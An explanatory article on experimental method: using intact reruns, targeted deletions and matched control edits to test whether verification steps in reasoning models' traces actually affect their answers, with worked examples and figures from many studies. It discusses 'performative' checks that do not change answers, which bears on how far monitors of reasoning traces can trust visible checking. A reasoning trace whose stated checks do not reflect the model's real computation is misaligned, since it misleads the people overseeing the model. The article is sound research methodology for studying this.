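# Matched control edits for testing whether a reasoning model's verification steps affect its answers

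## What is a verification step, and why does removing one call for a control edit?

Matched control edits are a method for testing whether a reasoning model's checks on its own work affect its answers. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length before it answers. Its reasoning trace is all the text it writes before the final answer, including any calls to tools such as a calculator. Traces often contain passages in which the model returns to a result, substitutes it into the problem and declares it correct. To test whether such a passage matters, an experimenter can delete it and see if the answer changes. But deleting almost any passage can change the answer, so the experimenter also makes a matched control edit, which deletes a similar passage that contains no check, and compares the outcomes of the two deletions.

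Whether verification steps affect answers has some practical importance, because safety researchers monitor reasoning traces for signs of error and misconduct, and a visible check can lead people to trust the answer that follows. That trust is justified only if the check can affect the answer.

### A short trace with a check in it

Take an invented problem. A shop sells pens at 3 dollars and notebooks at 5 dollars, and a customer pays 54 dollars for 14 items. How many notebooks did the customer buy? A model might write:

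1. Let n be the number of notebooks. Then there are 14 − n pens.
2. The total cost is 5n + 3(14 − n), which simplifies to 42 + 2n.
3. The customer paid 54, so 42 + 2n = 54, which gives 2n = 12 and n = 6.
4. So the customer bought 6 notebooks.
5. Let me check: 6 notebooks cost 30 and 8 pens cost 24, and 30 + 24 = 54, as it should be.
6. The total is right, so the answer stays at 6 notebooks.

The model then gives its final answer, 6. Steps 1 to 3 do the calculation, step 4 states an answer, and step 5 is a verification step. A verification step, or check, tests a result already reached, by recomputing it, substituting it back or comparing it with a condition. Step 5 is a check because the model had already reached 6. In *Apriel-Reasoner*, Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) sorted the steps of maths traces into eight types. They describe the model during a check as "testing, not producing",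 and warn that traces frequently state an answer and then carry on checking before they state it again, as happens here.

A check differs from backtracking, which means abandoning a line of reasoning. Suppose the model had made a mistake in step 3 and written n = 7. In step 5, it would then calculate that 7 notebooks cost 35 and 7 pens cost 21, and see that the total of 56 is wrong. Step 5 is still a check, even though n = 7 fails it. Backtracking starts in the next sentence, where the model drops the 7 and returns to 2n = 12. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (Li, Xi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, counting a step as verifying while the model assesses its path "without yet abandoning it". The distinction matters to an experimenter because deleting the check and the backtracking together also removes the correction, leaving nothing in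 the trace to contradict the wrong 7, whereas deleting only the check keeps the correction.

A restatement is another kind of step. Step 6, for example, repeats the 6 without computing anything. Restatements are common enough to outnumber the real checks in a careless search. In traces from a 15-billion-parameter model on the 30 problems of a 2025 mathematics competition, Pardinas and colleagues classed 5.3 per cent of steps as verification and 21.4 per cent as non-productive, which covers restatements, repeated derivations and filler. After further training by reinforcement learning, the shares were 8.1 and 14.2 per cent.

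The boundary is not always this clear. Pardinas and colleagues label a step non-productive if its conclusion already appears earlier in the trace, even if the step looks like verification. A calculation that the model repeats as a test could therefore be labelled non-productive, although it is a check under the definition above. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) uses a rule that is strict in a different way. Its classification prompt requires the step to refer explicitly to the model's own reasoning, so step 5 would probably fail without the words "Let me check". The steps an experimenter edits therefore depend on the labelling rule, which a later section discusses.

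A step that looks like a check also doesn't prove that the model is testing anything. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tracks the probability that models assign to their answers through 1,704 steps suspected of being empty. The answer did not change during those steps in any of the 314 cases, and the paper argues that real checking would have overturned at least a few. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that reflection after a stated answer rarely leads to a substantive revision. These findings are suggestive, but a check that passes also leaves the answer unchanged. Step 5 above would show the same lack of change whether or not the model would have caught a 7. Because observation alone has trouble separating an idle check from a successful one, researchers change the text.

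### Deleting the check and getting a new answer

The basic experiment starts from a finished trace. The experimenter deletes the check or replaces it with other text, obtains a new answer from the model and compares it with the original answer. The two common ways of obtaining the new answer measure different things.

In a forced answer, the experimenter gives the model the whole edited trace and makes it answer at once. For the notebook problem, the model would receive steps 1 to 4 and step 6, followed by an opening such as "So the answer is". Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) use this set-up in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* to find out which steps a model can do without. They shorten a trace, append a similar phrase, sample five answers and require at least four to be correct.

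A forced answer shows whether the model still needs the text of the check when it has the rest of the trace. In the example it almost certainly does not, because the number 6 appears in steps 3, 4 and 6, and the model can copy it from any of them. Nikankin and colleagues guard against copying by removing steps that give the answer away. They also cut each trace at the earliest point from which the model can answer correctly, and they describe what follows, including later verification, as trivially removable. This suits their purpose of finding the steps that lead to the answer. In a study of checks, however, a forced answer will tend to show no effect for any check that comes after the model has stated its result.

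The remaining text can also preserve the result of the deleted check. The model wrote step 6 with step 5 in view, so step 6 still opens with the check's result, "The total is right". If the model had corrected an error during a check, every later step might use the corrected value, and the forced answer would be right even with the check deleted. An unchanged forced answer therefore doesn't rule out that the check had a large effect on the trace as the model wrote it.

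With a regenerated continuation, the experimenter deals with this by dropping everything after the edit and letting the model continue from there. In the example, the model receives steps 1 to 4 and continues to a new final answer. This tests whether the check affects the reasoning that follows. However, a model that wrote "Let me check" after step 4 once is quite likely to write something similar again. In that case, the experimenter has only replaced one check with another and learned little about the effect of having no check.

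Long traces also contain more than one check before any edit. Li and colleagues labelled 25,978 steps in 100 traces from the model DeepSeek-R1. About 95 per cent of the steps were proposing or deducing something, and the rest, roughly a dozen in an average trace, were checking or backtracking. Deleting one of these leaves the others in place if the experimenter keeps the rest of the trace.

The choice between the two tests can change which steps look important. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) ran versions of both on the same 20 traces, sampling 100 answers or continuations at each sentence. Its forced-answer test differs slightly from the one defined above because it stopped the trace at the sentence being tested instead of keeping it to the end. With forced answers, sentences that carry out calculations shifted the answers most. With regenerated continuations, the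 larger effects came from sentences that make plans or express uncertainty, including backtracking. The paper's explanation is that an earlier plan may make a calculation inevitable, so the forced answer shifts when the calculation appears even though the plan had already determined it. A result from one test does not carry over to the other, so a study of checks has to report which test it used.

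Tests of this kind go back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), in which Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut written reasoning short or inserted a mistake into it and recorded how often the answer stayed the same. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues later questioned such edits in *Thought Branches* (2025), finding that handwritten insertions had small and unstable effects on models' decisions compared with sentences sampled from the model itself.

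### Why a changed answer does not show that the check mattered

If the experimenter deletes step 5 and the final answer changes, the loss of the check may not be the cause, because the deletion also had several other effects.

Removing a verification step also shortens the trace. A model does some computation for every piece of text it reads, so in principle length alone could help. Lanham and colleagues tested this by replacing all of the reasoning with dots, and found that adding more dots did not improve accuracy. This is evidence against an effect of length alone, but their model predates reasoning models, and its chains of thought averaged four sentences, compared with 144 in the traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied. On some tasks the dots slightly lowered accuracy, and Lanham and colleagues suggest this may be because the model had not seen such text in training.

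A milder problem is that the edit can leave a gap in the trace. With step 5 gone, "the total is right" still appears in step 6, although the model has not just worked out a total. This gap may lead the model to hesitate, start over or redo the sum, whatever the deleted sentence was about.

Deleting the step may also remove information the model needs for reasons unrelated to checking. Step 5 is the only place where the trace calculates that the pens cost 24 dollars. If the problem had also asked for the amount spent on pens, the model would have to recalculate it and could get it wrong, so the answer would change because of the missing arithmetic. Checks often include such extra results, since substituting an answer back into a problem tends to produce numbers that the main calculation skipped.

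Replacing the check avoids the gap but adds new content. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* describes an intervention that swaps a step for an incompatible alternative and regenerates what follows. For step 5, the replacement might be "30 + 24 = 56, which does not match". If the model then changes its answer, it may be responding to the false statement, and it might have given the answer 6 without any check.

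Finally, the answer may change for reasons unrelated to the edit. Models usually pick each word by a weighted random draw, so two runs from identical text can reach different answers, more often on some problems than others. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that their model solved in 25 to 75 per cent of attempts. On such a problem, even if the first attempt was correct, a second attempt from scratch will be wrong at least a quarter of the time without any edit. Reruns from late in a trace agree more often, but a single changed answer is still very weak evidence that the edit had an effect.

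### The three arms

To separate these influences, the experimenter runs the same trace under three conditions, or arms, and obtains the answer the same way in each. The intact rerun repeats the unedited trace under the same settings. The targeted edit removes or replaces the check. The matched control edit makes the same change to a step that is not a check, drawn at random from steps similar to the check in position, length and style.

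| Arm | The notebook trace | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intact rerun | All six steps stay | Chance in sampling |
| Targeted edit | Step 5 goes | Chance, disruption from the edit, loss of the check and anything else it contained |
| Matched control edit | Step 5 stays and another step goes, for example step 3 | Chance, disruption from the edit, loss of whatever the other step contained |

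The table describes a forced answer. If the continuation is regenerated instead, the intact rerun keeps the trace through the end of the check, and the model generates everything after it.

The intact rerun shows how many answers change by chance. The matched control edit also captures generic disruption, which is the effect of altering the text at all, regardless of what was removed. If 20 answers in 100 change after checks are removed and 19 change after comparable steps are removed, the 20 is poor evidence that checking matters, even if far fewer answers change in intact reruns.

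The comparison depends on a fair control, which is hard to find in the notebook trace. Step 3 resembles the check in step 5 in length and in its mixture of words and arithmetic, but it is where the model solves for n. If the model regenerates the rest of the trace after step 3 is removed, it has to solve the equation again and may make an error, so the comparison will make the check look less important than it is. Step 6 is closer to the check but merely repeats the answer. Removing it will probably change nothing, so the check will look important by comparison even if it contributed only a sum. An experimenter who picks controls by hand can therefore get either result, which is the reason to draw them at random from a pool of similar steps. A six-step trace is too short to provide such a pool, but traces of a hundred steps or more usually do. However, no published study appears to have deleted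 verification steps and matched its controls on position, length and style together.

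## What does the difference between a targeted edit and a control edit measure?

Suppose an experimenter runs the three arms on 200 traces, each with one check to remove, and the final answer changes in 12 traces (6 per cent) on the intact rerun, 28 (14 per cent) after the targeted edit and 22 (11 per cent) after the matched control edit. Removing the checks seems to change the answer in an extra 8 per cent of traces when compared with the intact reruns, but only an extra 3 per cent when compared with the control edits.

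A difference of 3 percentage points on 200 traces is only six answers, and a later section covers the tests needed for such small counts. Even in an experiment large enough to rule out chance, the 3 points would equal the effect of losing the check only under some fairly demanding assumptions.

### The three rates as sums

Each answer-change rate is the sum of the sources of change already listed for its arm:

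- Intact rerun = chance changes
- Targeted edit = chance changes + disruption + loss of the check
- Control edit = chance changes + disruption + loss of the control step

Subtracting the control rate from the targeted rate removes the chance changes and leaves:

- Difference = (disruption from the targeted edit − disruption from the control edit) + (loss of the check − loss of the control step)

The difference between the effects of the targeted edit and the control edit equals the effect of losing the check if both edits disrupt the model equally and the control step contributed nothing. Treating each edit's effect as the sum of the disruption and the loss of the step also assumes that disruption does not change how harmful it is to lose a check.

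Medical researchers make the same subtraction when they compare a drug with a placebo. *When does the placebo effect have an impact on network meta-analysis results?* treats equal placebo effects in both arms and additivity as separate assumptions, since either can fail without the other. *Are we drawing the right conclusions from randomised placebo-controlled trials?* adds that researchers need to be confident the placebo has no specific effect on the illness before they conclude that a drug does nothing because it failed to beat the placebo. Likewise, if removing checks changes no more answers than removing control steps, the checks may contribute nothing to the answers, or the control steps may have been useful.

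*REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on evidence rather than on reasoning traces. Three models answered questions that required facts from several passages. On one benchmark, they averaged 87.4 per cent correct with the full text, 65.4 per cent after one needed passage was deleted, and 87.3 per cent after a similar amount of background text was deleted instead. Almost all of the 22-point fall therefore came from losing the evidence. On a benchmark with false chains of reasoning planted in the text, however, deleting an ordinary irrelevant passage lowered accuracy from 63.8 to 59.9 per cent. Comparing only with the full text would have put the effect of the missing evidence there at 27.5 points, rather than the 23.6 measured against the control.

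Individual answers also changed, even though the overall scores of 87.4 and 87.3 per cent were nearly identical. On the first benchmark, after the background deletion, each model wrongly answered between 2 and 3.5 per cent of the questions it had previously got right, while other answers went from wrong to right. An answer-change rate counts changes in both directions, so they don't cancel out, but it should be reported with the number of answers that improved and the number that got worse. Tao and colleagues also ran most conditions only once. Without a rerun of the intact reasoning, it is impossible to tell how much of the 2 to 3.5 per cent was due to disruption and how much to chance.

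### When the parts do not add up

To disrupt the model equally, the targeted and control edits must at least be the same kind of edit. Nikankin and colleagues found that deleting a step or replacing it with filler generally disturbed a model more than paraphrasing it did. If the targeted edit deleted a check and the control edit only paraphrased a step, the difference between them would include some of the extra disruption from deletion, which would look like an effect of checking. Even two deletions can disrupt the model unequally if one comes earlier, removes more text or breaks a more conspicuous sequence, which is why the edits are matched on position, length and style.

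Interaction is harder to deal with. Its simplest form arises because an answer counts as changed only once. In the invented example, the control edit leaves 178 of the 200 answers unchanged. If losing the check acts independently of everything else, it changes 6 of those 178, or 3.4 per cent, which is close enough to the 3 per cent of all 200. But if the control edit changed 60 per cent of answers, a check whose loss changes a fifth of the rest would add only 8 percentage points. *Randomised Controlled Trials May Underestimate Drug Effects* describes the same ceiling in medicine, where a very large placebo response leaves little room for a drug to show a benefit. It also points out that researchers have long assumed the additive model without proving it.

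In Tao and colleagues' data, the separate effects of two kinds of misleading evidence do not sum to their combined effect. The test inserted each kind separately and then both together, using 73 questions. GPT-4o, an older model, started at 68.5 per cent accuracy. One kind lowered its accuracy by 37.0 points and the other by 43.8, a total of 80.8 points, which is more than its starting accuracy. With both kinds present, accuracy fell by 52.1 points, so the two kinds must have spoiled many of the same answers.

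For verification steps, the interaction could make the measured effect of a check either smaller or larger. A model that recalculates after the edit would replace the deleted check and hide its value. Or the edit may lead the model into an error that the check would have caught, which makes the check more valuable in the edited trace than in the original.

### Random controls and inert controls

The control edits in the invented example removed randomly chosen steps that were not checks. Some of those steps would be calculations or plans and others restatements, so the measured effect of removing a control step is an average across these different kinds. An experimenter who uses random controls learns whether a check matters more than an ordinary step of similar position, length and style. Macar and colleagues made a similar comparison by repeating their insertions at random positions, as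 a baseline for the positions they had identified as important.

Whether a check matters beyond disruption is a different question. Answering it requires an inert step as the control, meaning a step whose removal leaves no gap in the written argument, such as a restatement. The two kinds of control can give quite different answers. The invented breakdown below shows two situations that would both produce the counts of 12, 28 and 22.

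| Number of changed answers in 200 | Ordinary steps contribute something | Ordinary steps contribute nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 12 | 12 |
| Disruption | 4 | 10 |
| Loss of the control step | 6 | 0 |
| **Total after the random control edit** | **22** | **22** |
| Loss of the check | 12 | 6 |
| **Total after the targeted edit** | **28** | **28** |
| Expected total after an inert control edit | 16 | 22 |

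If ordinary steps contribute something, losing the check changes 6 per cent of answers, twice the 3-point estimate from the random control. That estimate is right only if ordinary steps contribute nothing. The original three arms can't distinguish these cases, but a fourth arm with inert controls could, because the number of changed answers in it would be either 16 or 22.

The underestimate gets worse when the control edits remove calculations that the model needs, such as step 3 of the notebook trace. Suppose every control edit removed such a calculation and this loss changed 12 answers, with chance and disruption as in the middle column. The control edits would change 28 answers, the same number as the targeted edits. The difference would be zero, so the checks would appear to have no effect even though losing them changed 12 answers. If losing the calculations changed more than 12 answers,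 the difference would be negative.

Negative differences occur in practice. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) used an attribution method to pick the steps that appeared to influence the answer most, suppressed them, and compared the effect with that of suppressing other steps at matched positions. Of the 70 nonzero results, 33 were positive and 37 negative. The method may have picked the wrong steps, or many of the control steps may have mattered as well, but the signs alone are not enough to tell which.

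A random draw should make this problem milder than a badly chosen control would. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) estimates how much each step affects a model's prediction, and reports that nearly 60 per cent of the steps Qwen3.6-35B wrote on a maths benchmark had minimal effect. Nikankin and colleagues also note that models can often recover from an edit to an important step because other steps repeat its content. A random control therefore often removes something the model doesn't need. But the remaining steps may contribute a good deal, which would raise the average control effect that is subtracted from the effect of the targeted edit.

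Inert controls have the opposite weakness, because a step that looks inert may not be. Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, notes that deleting a restatement leaves the argument intact but can change which solution an automatic scoring system selects. *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026) found a related problem when it tested whether shortening a model's earlier reasoning affects what the model writes next. Its control paraphrased the earlier reasoning at roughly the original length, which should have been harmless, yet correct results fell from 68 to 59 out of 69. The paper therefore does not attribute the contrast with the shortened versions to length alone.

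A control can also contain part of what the experimenter is trying to remove. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies why small models repeat a tool call that has just failed, and tests whether seeing the exact failed call in the error message causes this. Its placebo message shows a different failed call that shares most of its text with the original, so it encourages some of the same copying. The paper reports the remaining difference as a lower bound on the effect of the exact call. The same reasoning applies when a control step does some checking of its own, because deleting it removes part of what the targeted edit removes.

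It is sensible to use both controls if the budget allows, and to report the two differences separately. *Ghost Echoes* (2026) does this for deletions from a searchable database. It measures how much the search results shift when nothing is deleted, when an unrelated record is deleted, and when a close neighbour of the target is deleted, and it treats the neighbour as the strictest baseline. When the target is a check, and if the other assumptions hold, the difference from random controls will usually be too small and the difference from inert controls about right. If removing restatements is less disruptive than removing checks, the difference from inert controls will be too large, and the true value probably lies between the two.

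### ChainCheck and the missing fourth cell

In *ChainCheck*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) separate a model's response to the signs of editing from its response to the damage an edit does. Like Tao and colleagues, they edited evidence rather than reasoning traces. Their systems judge whether a set of passages contains enough information to answer a question. In an invented example, one passage might name Ana Ruiz as the director of a film, and a later passage might give Ana Ruiz's birthplace. Her name links the passages into a chain that answers the question of where the director was born.

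The researchers sort the passage sets into cells by whether the chain is intact and whether the text shows signs of editing.

| | No edit | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| **Chain intact** | A: original passages | B: the name replaced in both passages |
| **Chain broken** | C: does not exist | D: the name replaced in the later passage only |

A reader can still find the director's birthplace if both passages now refer to Eva Lind, but not if only the later passage does. Cell A corresponds to the intact rerun, B to the control edit, and D to the targeted edit.

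The usual test for such systems compares A with D, so it can't separate the effect of the edit from the effect of the damage. Han and colleagues measure the two separately, comparing A with B for the edit effect and B with D for the chain effect. The edit effect is the share of cases in which a system scores A, the less altered version, above B, minus one half. The chain effect is the share in which it scores B, the unbroken version, above D, minus one half. For both, zero means no preference and 0.5 means the system always prefers the less altered or unbroken version.

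On 324 passage sets, the systems trained to tell A from D treated the edited but intact sets in B almost as if they were broken, with edit effects between 0.31 and 0.44. The simplest of them, which reads a single layer of a language model, told A from D about 97 per cent of the time but had a chain effect of about zero. On another benchmark, a language model that scored each passage separately, and so could not follow the chain, told A from D 99.7 per cent of the time.

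This control was still unbalanced, because B has two edited passages and D has one. Han and colleagues therefore built a version of D that also replaces the name in the earlier passage with a third name, so that both cells contain two edits and the chain stays broken. On a further set of 122 questions, this reversed the sign of the simple system's chain effect, from −0.21 to +0.18. They caution that the added edit may also have made the text less natural, so the number of edits may not fully explain the change.

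Cell C would be unedited text with a broken chain. Breaking the chain requires an edit, so the design has three cells instead of four. Researchers can't estimate the interaction without C, because they would need to compare the effect of breaking the chain in edited text (B to D) with its effect in unedited text (A to C). They can measure only the effect in edited text.

Experiments on verification steps have the same gap. They lack a condition in which the original trace has no check and shows no sign that anything was removed. A trace that the model happened to write without a check can't serve as this condition, because its other steps would differ too. The difference between targeted and control edits therefore measures the effect of losing a check in a trace that has already been disturbed. Applying that result to undisturbed traces assumes that losing a check has the same effect whether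 or not the trace has been disturbed.

Han and colleagues went somewhat further with a crossed design that uses two replacement names. Every edited passage appears once in an intact chain and once in a broken one, so a system that only adds up its reactions to the separate passages scores zero. All 11 systems scored well above zero. But a program that only compares the two names gets the maximum score, so the result shows that the systems detect mismatched names, but not that they follow the reasoning. The crossed design also lacks cell C.

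The findings about particular systems are less secure than the design. Two patterns that the researchers had specified in advance failed to replicate on an independent set of 2,276 questions. They also found that, for one model, processing the same inputs in different batches reversed the comparison of A with D in 17 of 2,214 cases. Processing intact reruns in one batch and edited traces in another could therefore produce chance changes that don't cancel.

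### Checks that confirm and checks that correct

Even with good controls, the difference is an average over checks that did different things. Removing a check that confirmed a right answer has little effect, because the model already had that answer and will probably keep it. Removing a check that caught an error can have a much larger effect, since the model may then carry the error into its final answer.

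Most checks confirm the result they test. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after first reaching a possible answer to a maths problem. More than 90 per cent of these passages left the answer unchanged, and mostly fewer than 2 per cent turned a wrong answer into a right one. *Self-Verification Dilemma*, which includes checks on intermediate results, found that 85 to 95 per cent of checks confirmed the existing result. At that rate, a random sample of 200 checks would contain about 10 to 30 that corrected anything.

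The invented example could therefore divide as follows, with 20 correcting checks.

| Changed answers | 180 confirming checks | 20 correcting checks | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact rerun | 10 (6%) | 2 (10%) | 12 (6%) |
| Targeted edit | 18 (10%) | 10 (50%) | 28 (14%) |
| Matched control edit | 18 (10%) | 4 (20%) | 22 (11%) |
| **Targeted minus control** | **0 points** | **30 points** | **3 points** |

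Removing a confirming check has no more effect than its control edit, while removing a correcting check changes nearly a third more of the answers than its control does, so the average of 3 points describes neither group. The experimenter has to compare each check with its own control, because traces that contain errors tend to come from harder problems, where any edit is more likely to change the answer. The experimenter also has to label the checks from the original traces before seeing any results. Otherwise, they might label a check "correcting" because removing it changed the answer.

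Confirming checks should be divided by whether the answer they confirm is right or wrong. Kang and colleagues count a passage as confirmatory whenever the answer stays the same, even if the model is reaffirming a wrong one. Deleting a check that approved a wrong answer might lead the model to find its mistake, so a changed answer there could be an improvement and should be counted separately from a right answer that turned wrong.

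Because checks rarely correct an error, an experimenter can also end up testing the wrong ones. Kang and colleagues cut traces off at a possible answer and had the model finish from there. Fewer than 0.5 per cent ended with a different answer, but they had selected traces that ended correctly and stated the right answer more than six times, so later checks had almost nothing to correct. On the easiest problems in another maths benchmark, *TRACES* (2026) counted an average of 0.25 checking or concluding steps before the model first reached the right answer and 10.31 after it. An experiment that draws checks at random from easy problems will therefore consist almost entirely of checks with no error left to correct.

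Checks made during the working look more useful. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, counted 19.1 of these per trace, against 6.1 checks of a whole solution. Where such a check explicitly corrected an earlier step, 64 per cent of the original steps were correct, compared with 84 per cent of the corrected versions. The originals led to a right final answer in 5 per cent of cases and the corrected versions in 20 per cent. Lee and colleagues traced how steps were linked in the written argument but deleted nothing, so the model might have recovered from some of the errors without the corrections. Still, their figures suggest that deleting corrections made before the model has reached an answer will have the largest effect, if deletion has any effect.

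An experimenter can allow for this by oversampling correcting checks, say by taking 100 of each kind. The plain average of that sample would overestimate how much checks matter in ordinary traces, so the experimenter has to weight each group by its natural share. With the rates in the invented table, the weighted average is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 30 = 3 points, the same as before.

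## How should a control edit be matched in position?

Suppose an experimenter deletes a check at step 90 of a 100-step trace and, as the control, a calculation at step 10. After the first edit, the model still has nearly all of its earlier reasoning to use, while after the second it may have little more than the problem and a plan. The text after the edit also differs, and the model can detect a gap or redo a lost calculation there. By step 90, an answer has probably also appeared in the trace, perhaps several times, and the model can copy it.

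In a forced answer, the model's chance to recover from an edit depends on how much text remains after it. In a regenerated continuation, that text is discarded, so the chance depends on how much the model may still write. Experimenters usually set a limit in tokens, the pieces of words that models read and write. *ROM* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of when to stop a model's reasoning, allowed 8,192 tokens per response. One of the models it tested, Gemma-4-12B, averaged 7,636 tokens on a set of competition problems, so many of its traces were probably reaching the limit. Under such a limit, an edit at token 7,000 leaves fewer than 1,200 tokens for finding a new answer, while an edit at token 4,000 leaves more than 4,000. Both continuations need enough tokens to finish.

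### Four measures of position

In an invented example, one trace has 100 steps, first states an answer at step 55, and has a check at step 60. A second trace of the same problem has 200 steps and first states an answer at step 150. The table compares the check with five possible controls.

| Step | Step number | Fraction of trace | Steps left | Side of first stated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Check, first trace** | **60** | **60%** | **40** | **After** |
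| A, first trace | 52 | 52% | 48 | Before |
| B, first trace | 68 | 68% | 32 | After |
| C, second trace | 60 | 30% | 140 | Before |
| D, second trace | 120 | 60% | 80 | Before |
| E, second trace | 160 | 80% | 40 | After |

C has the same step number as the check, but 100 more steps follow it than follow the check. D is at the same fraction of its trace as the check, but the model has not yet stated an answer. E has the same number of steps left as the check and also comes after the model has stated an answer, but it has 100 more steps of reasoning before it.

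A and B show why it is better to take the control from the same trace as the check. Within a single trace, two steps that are close in number are also close in fraction and in distance from the end. A and B are each eight steps from the check, so they are equally close on the first three measures and differ only in which side of the answer they fall on. The choice between these three measures matters again when the experimenter applies one tolerance to traces of different lengths, since ten steps is a tenth of a 100-step trace and half of a 20-step one.

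Using the same trace also holds the difficulty of the problem constant. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) illustrates the risk of not doing so. Errors in the reasoning carried through to the answer in 33.5 per cent of cases when they came early, 27.4 per cent in the middle and 22.5 per cent late, which suggests that early errors affect the answer most. But among cases with three or four steps left, the rates were 29.4, 23.1 and 30.6 per cent, with late errors carrying through slightly more often than early ones. The paper attributes most of that late figure to one harder set of tasks, and its samples were too small to separate the effects of position, remaining steps and difficulty.

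Whether an edit comes before or after the first stated answer is the only position measure that needs a label, because someone has to find that answer in the text. This looks feasible. Wang and colleagues had a language model divide responses into solution attempts and mark the first correct one. A human annotator who could not see the model's labels chose the same attempt in 90 of 100 responses, and was within one attempt in 99. Finding the first stated answer is a similar task, although that answer may be wrong.

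### The last line of a worked solution

An edit that changes the stated answer can have such a large effect that it seems to reveal something about late reasoning in general. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) demonstrated this with GSM8K, a set of school maths problems whose worked solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Garcia divided each solution into thirds and corrupted one third at a time, adding one to numbers and swapping operations such as plus and minus, while keeping the length and grammar of the steps. The model then read the whole solution and gave an answer, much as in a forced answer. Garcia repeated the test with a placeholder sentence in place of the final answer line.

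The study covers ten open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen3, Phi and Mistral lines, plus a Qwen model trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. Most are instruction-following models rather than reasoning models. The main result comes from the smallest, Qwen 2.5-3B, which answers only 6 per cent of the problems correctly from the question alone.

| Part corrupted | Correct, answer line present | Correct, answer line removed |
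|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| First third | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| Middle third | 97.0% | 89.7% |
| Last third | 21.0% | 92.0% |

With the answer line present, corrupting the last third lowers accuracy by 76 percentage points, while corrupting the rest has no effect. The drop is large because the corruption also changed the answer line, and the model was mostly taking its answer from that line. With the answer line removed, corrupting the last third lowers accuracy by only 4 points, and the middle third becomes the most sensitive.

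Garcia reports p = 0.022 on 300 problems. That p-value comes from a test of whether the remaining 4-point loss differs from zero (18 answers got worse and 6 improved), not whether the loss shrank nineteenfold. The 95 per cent interval for the remaining loss is 0.8 to 7.2 points, so even if the 76-point loss is exact, the ratio could be anywhere from about 10 to 95. The paper also describes the two conditions as matched on 300 problems, but its tables give the 76-point loss for 100. The gap between 76 and 4 points is large even with these doubts, but the ratio of 19 is only approximate.

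The placeholder itself also changed answers. When an otherwise intact solution ended with one version, "Therefore. Let me verify this computation.", Qwen 2.5-7B put a minus sign in front of the right number on 94 of 100 problems. This matters to anyone who edits checks, because the sentence only announced a check. Garcia switched to a more neutral sentence for several of the replications.

| Model | Loss from corrupting the last third, answer line present | Same, answer line removed |
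|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B (76 problems) | 97.4 points | 10.5 points |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 17 points | 2 points |
| Phi-3-mini | 21 points | 2-point gain |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, competition maths | 63 points | 3 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 points | 2.7 points |

The first four rows agree with the main result. For Qwen 2.5-7B, removing the answer line lowered accuracy from 60.6 to 27.3 per cent before any corruption, so Garcia compared only the 76 problems that the model solved both with and without the line. Garcia also counts the Qwen3-8B row as a replication, but it is harder to count as one. In thinking mode, that model lost no accuracy when the answer line was present, and the small loss appeared only after the line was removed. Qwen 2.5-32B lost at most 2 points anywhere without the line, but the paper has no matching figures with the line in place.

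Garcia also left the reasoning correct and put a wrong answer in the last line. Qwen 2.5-3B gave that answer on 63 per cent of 500 problems. Mistral-7B did so on 98 per cent, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 on 30 per cent and Qwen 2.5-32B on 1 per cent. The effect therefore seems to weaken in larger models, though Garcia tested none of the much larger frontier models. In a related test, the 3B model scored 95 per cent when the reasoning was corrupted but the answer line was correct, and 40 per cent when the reasoning was correct but the answer line was wrong.

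The line's content and position both mattered. When Garcia moved the wrong answer to a header before the question, Qwen 2.5-7B followed it on 2 per cent of problems, compared with 59 per cent when the wrong answer came last. In another test, a final sentence with no answer did not lead the model to the wrong answer in any of 100 attempts.

In these experiments, the model reads finished reasoning. To test whether the answer was already settled while the model was writing, Garcia stopped Qwen 2.5-3B after each step of its own solution and asked for an answer. The model was right on 2 per cent of problems after one step, 27 per cent after three and 56 per cent after the full solution. For Qwen 2.5-7B, the figures were 2, 14 and 49 per cent. The early steps therefore had an effect when the model wrote them, even though corrupting them later made little difference. A check may also affect the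 answer as the model writes it, even if corrupting it later changes little.

Garcia proposes that every study of this kind meet three requirements:

1. Compare accuracy with and without the reasoning. If the model does as well from the question alone, edits to the reasoning reveal little.
2. Record where the text states the final answer.
3. Test edits at the beginning, middle and end separately.

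### Pairing a check that restates the answer

The second requirement matters for verification steps because many of them end by repeating the result, as in "30 + 24 = 54, so the answer is 6". Deleting that sentence removes both a test and a copy of the answer. If the control edit deletes a calculation a few steps earlier that doesn't mention the answer, the two edits are close in position, but only the first removes something the model can copy. The difference between their effects will then include the effect of losing the copy, and the check will seem more useful than it was.

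One solution is to require that the control also state the answer. This usually means choosing a restatement, so the comparison has the strengths and weaknesses of an inert control. Another solution is to split the sentence, delete only "30 + 24 = 54", and leave "so the answer is 6" in place in every arm. Splitting allows a wider choice of controls, though the remaining clause may read oddly without the sum before it. It also keeps the check's conclusion, which can hide the effect of a check that corrected something when the answer is forced.

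An experimenter could instead remove every statement of the answer from all the arms. That makes the arms equal, but Garcia's results for Qwen 2.5-7B suggest it can also produce a trace the model no longer handles well. After a fall from 60.6 to 27.3 per cent, the main edit would be tested on a different kind of text from the original trace.

The last statement of the answer needs separate treatment because each trace has only one, and Garcia's header test suggests that an earlier statement is a poor substitute. If a check contains the last statement, no other step in the same trace can fully match it, so the experimenter should split the check or analyse such cases separately. This problem is probably smaller in long traces that repeat the answer several times, like those of Kang and colleagues, than in Garcia's short solutions.

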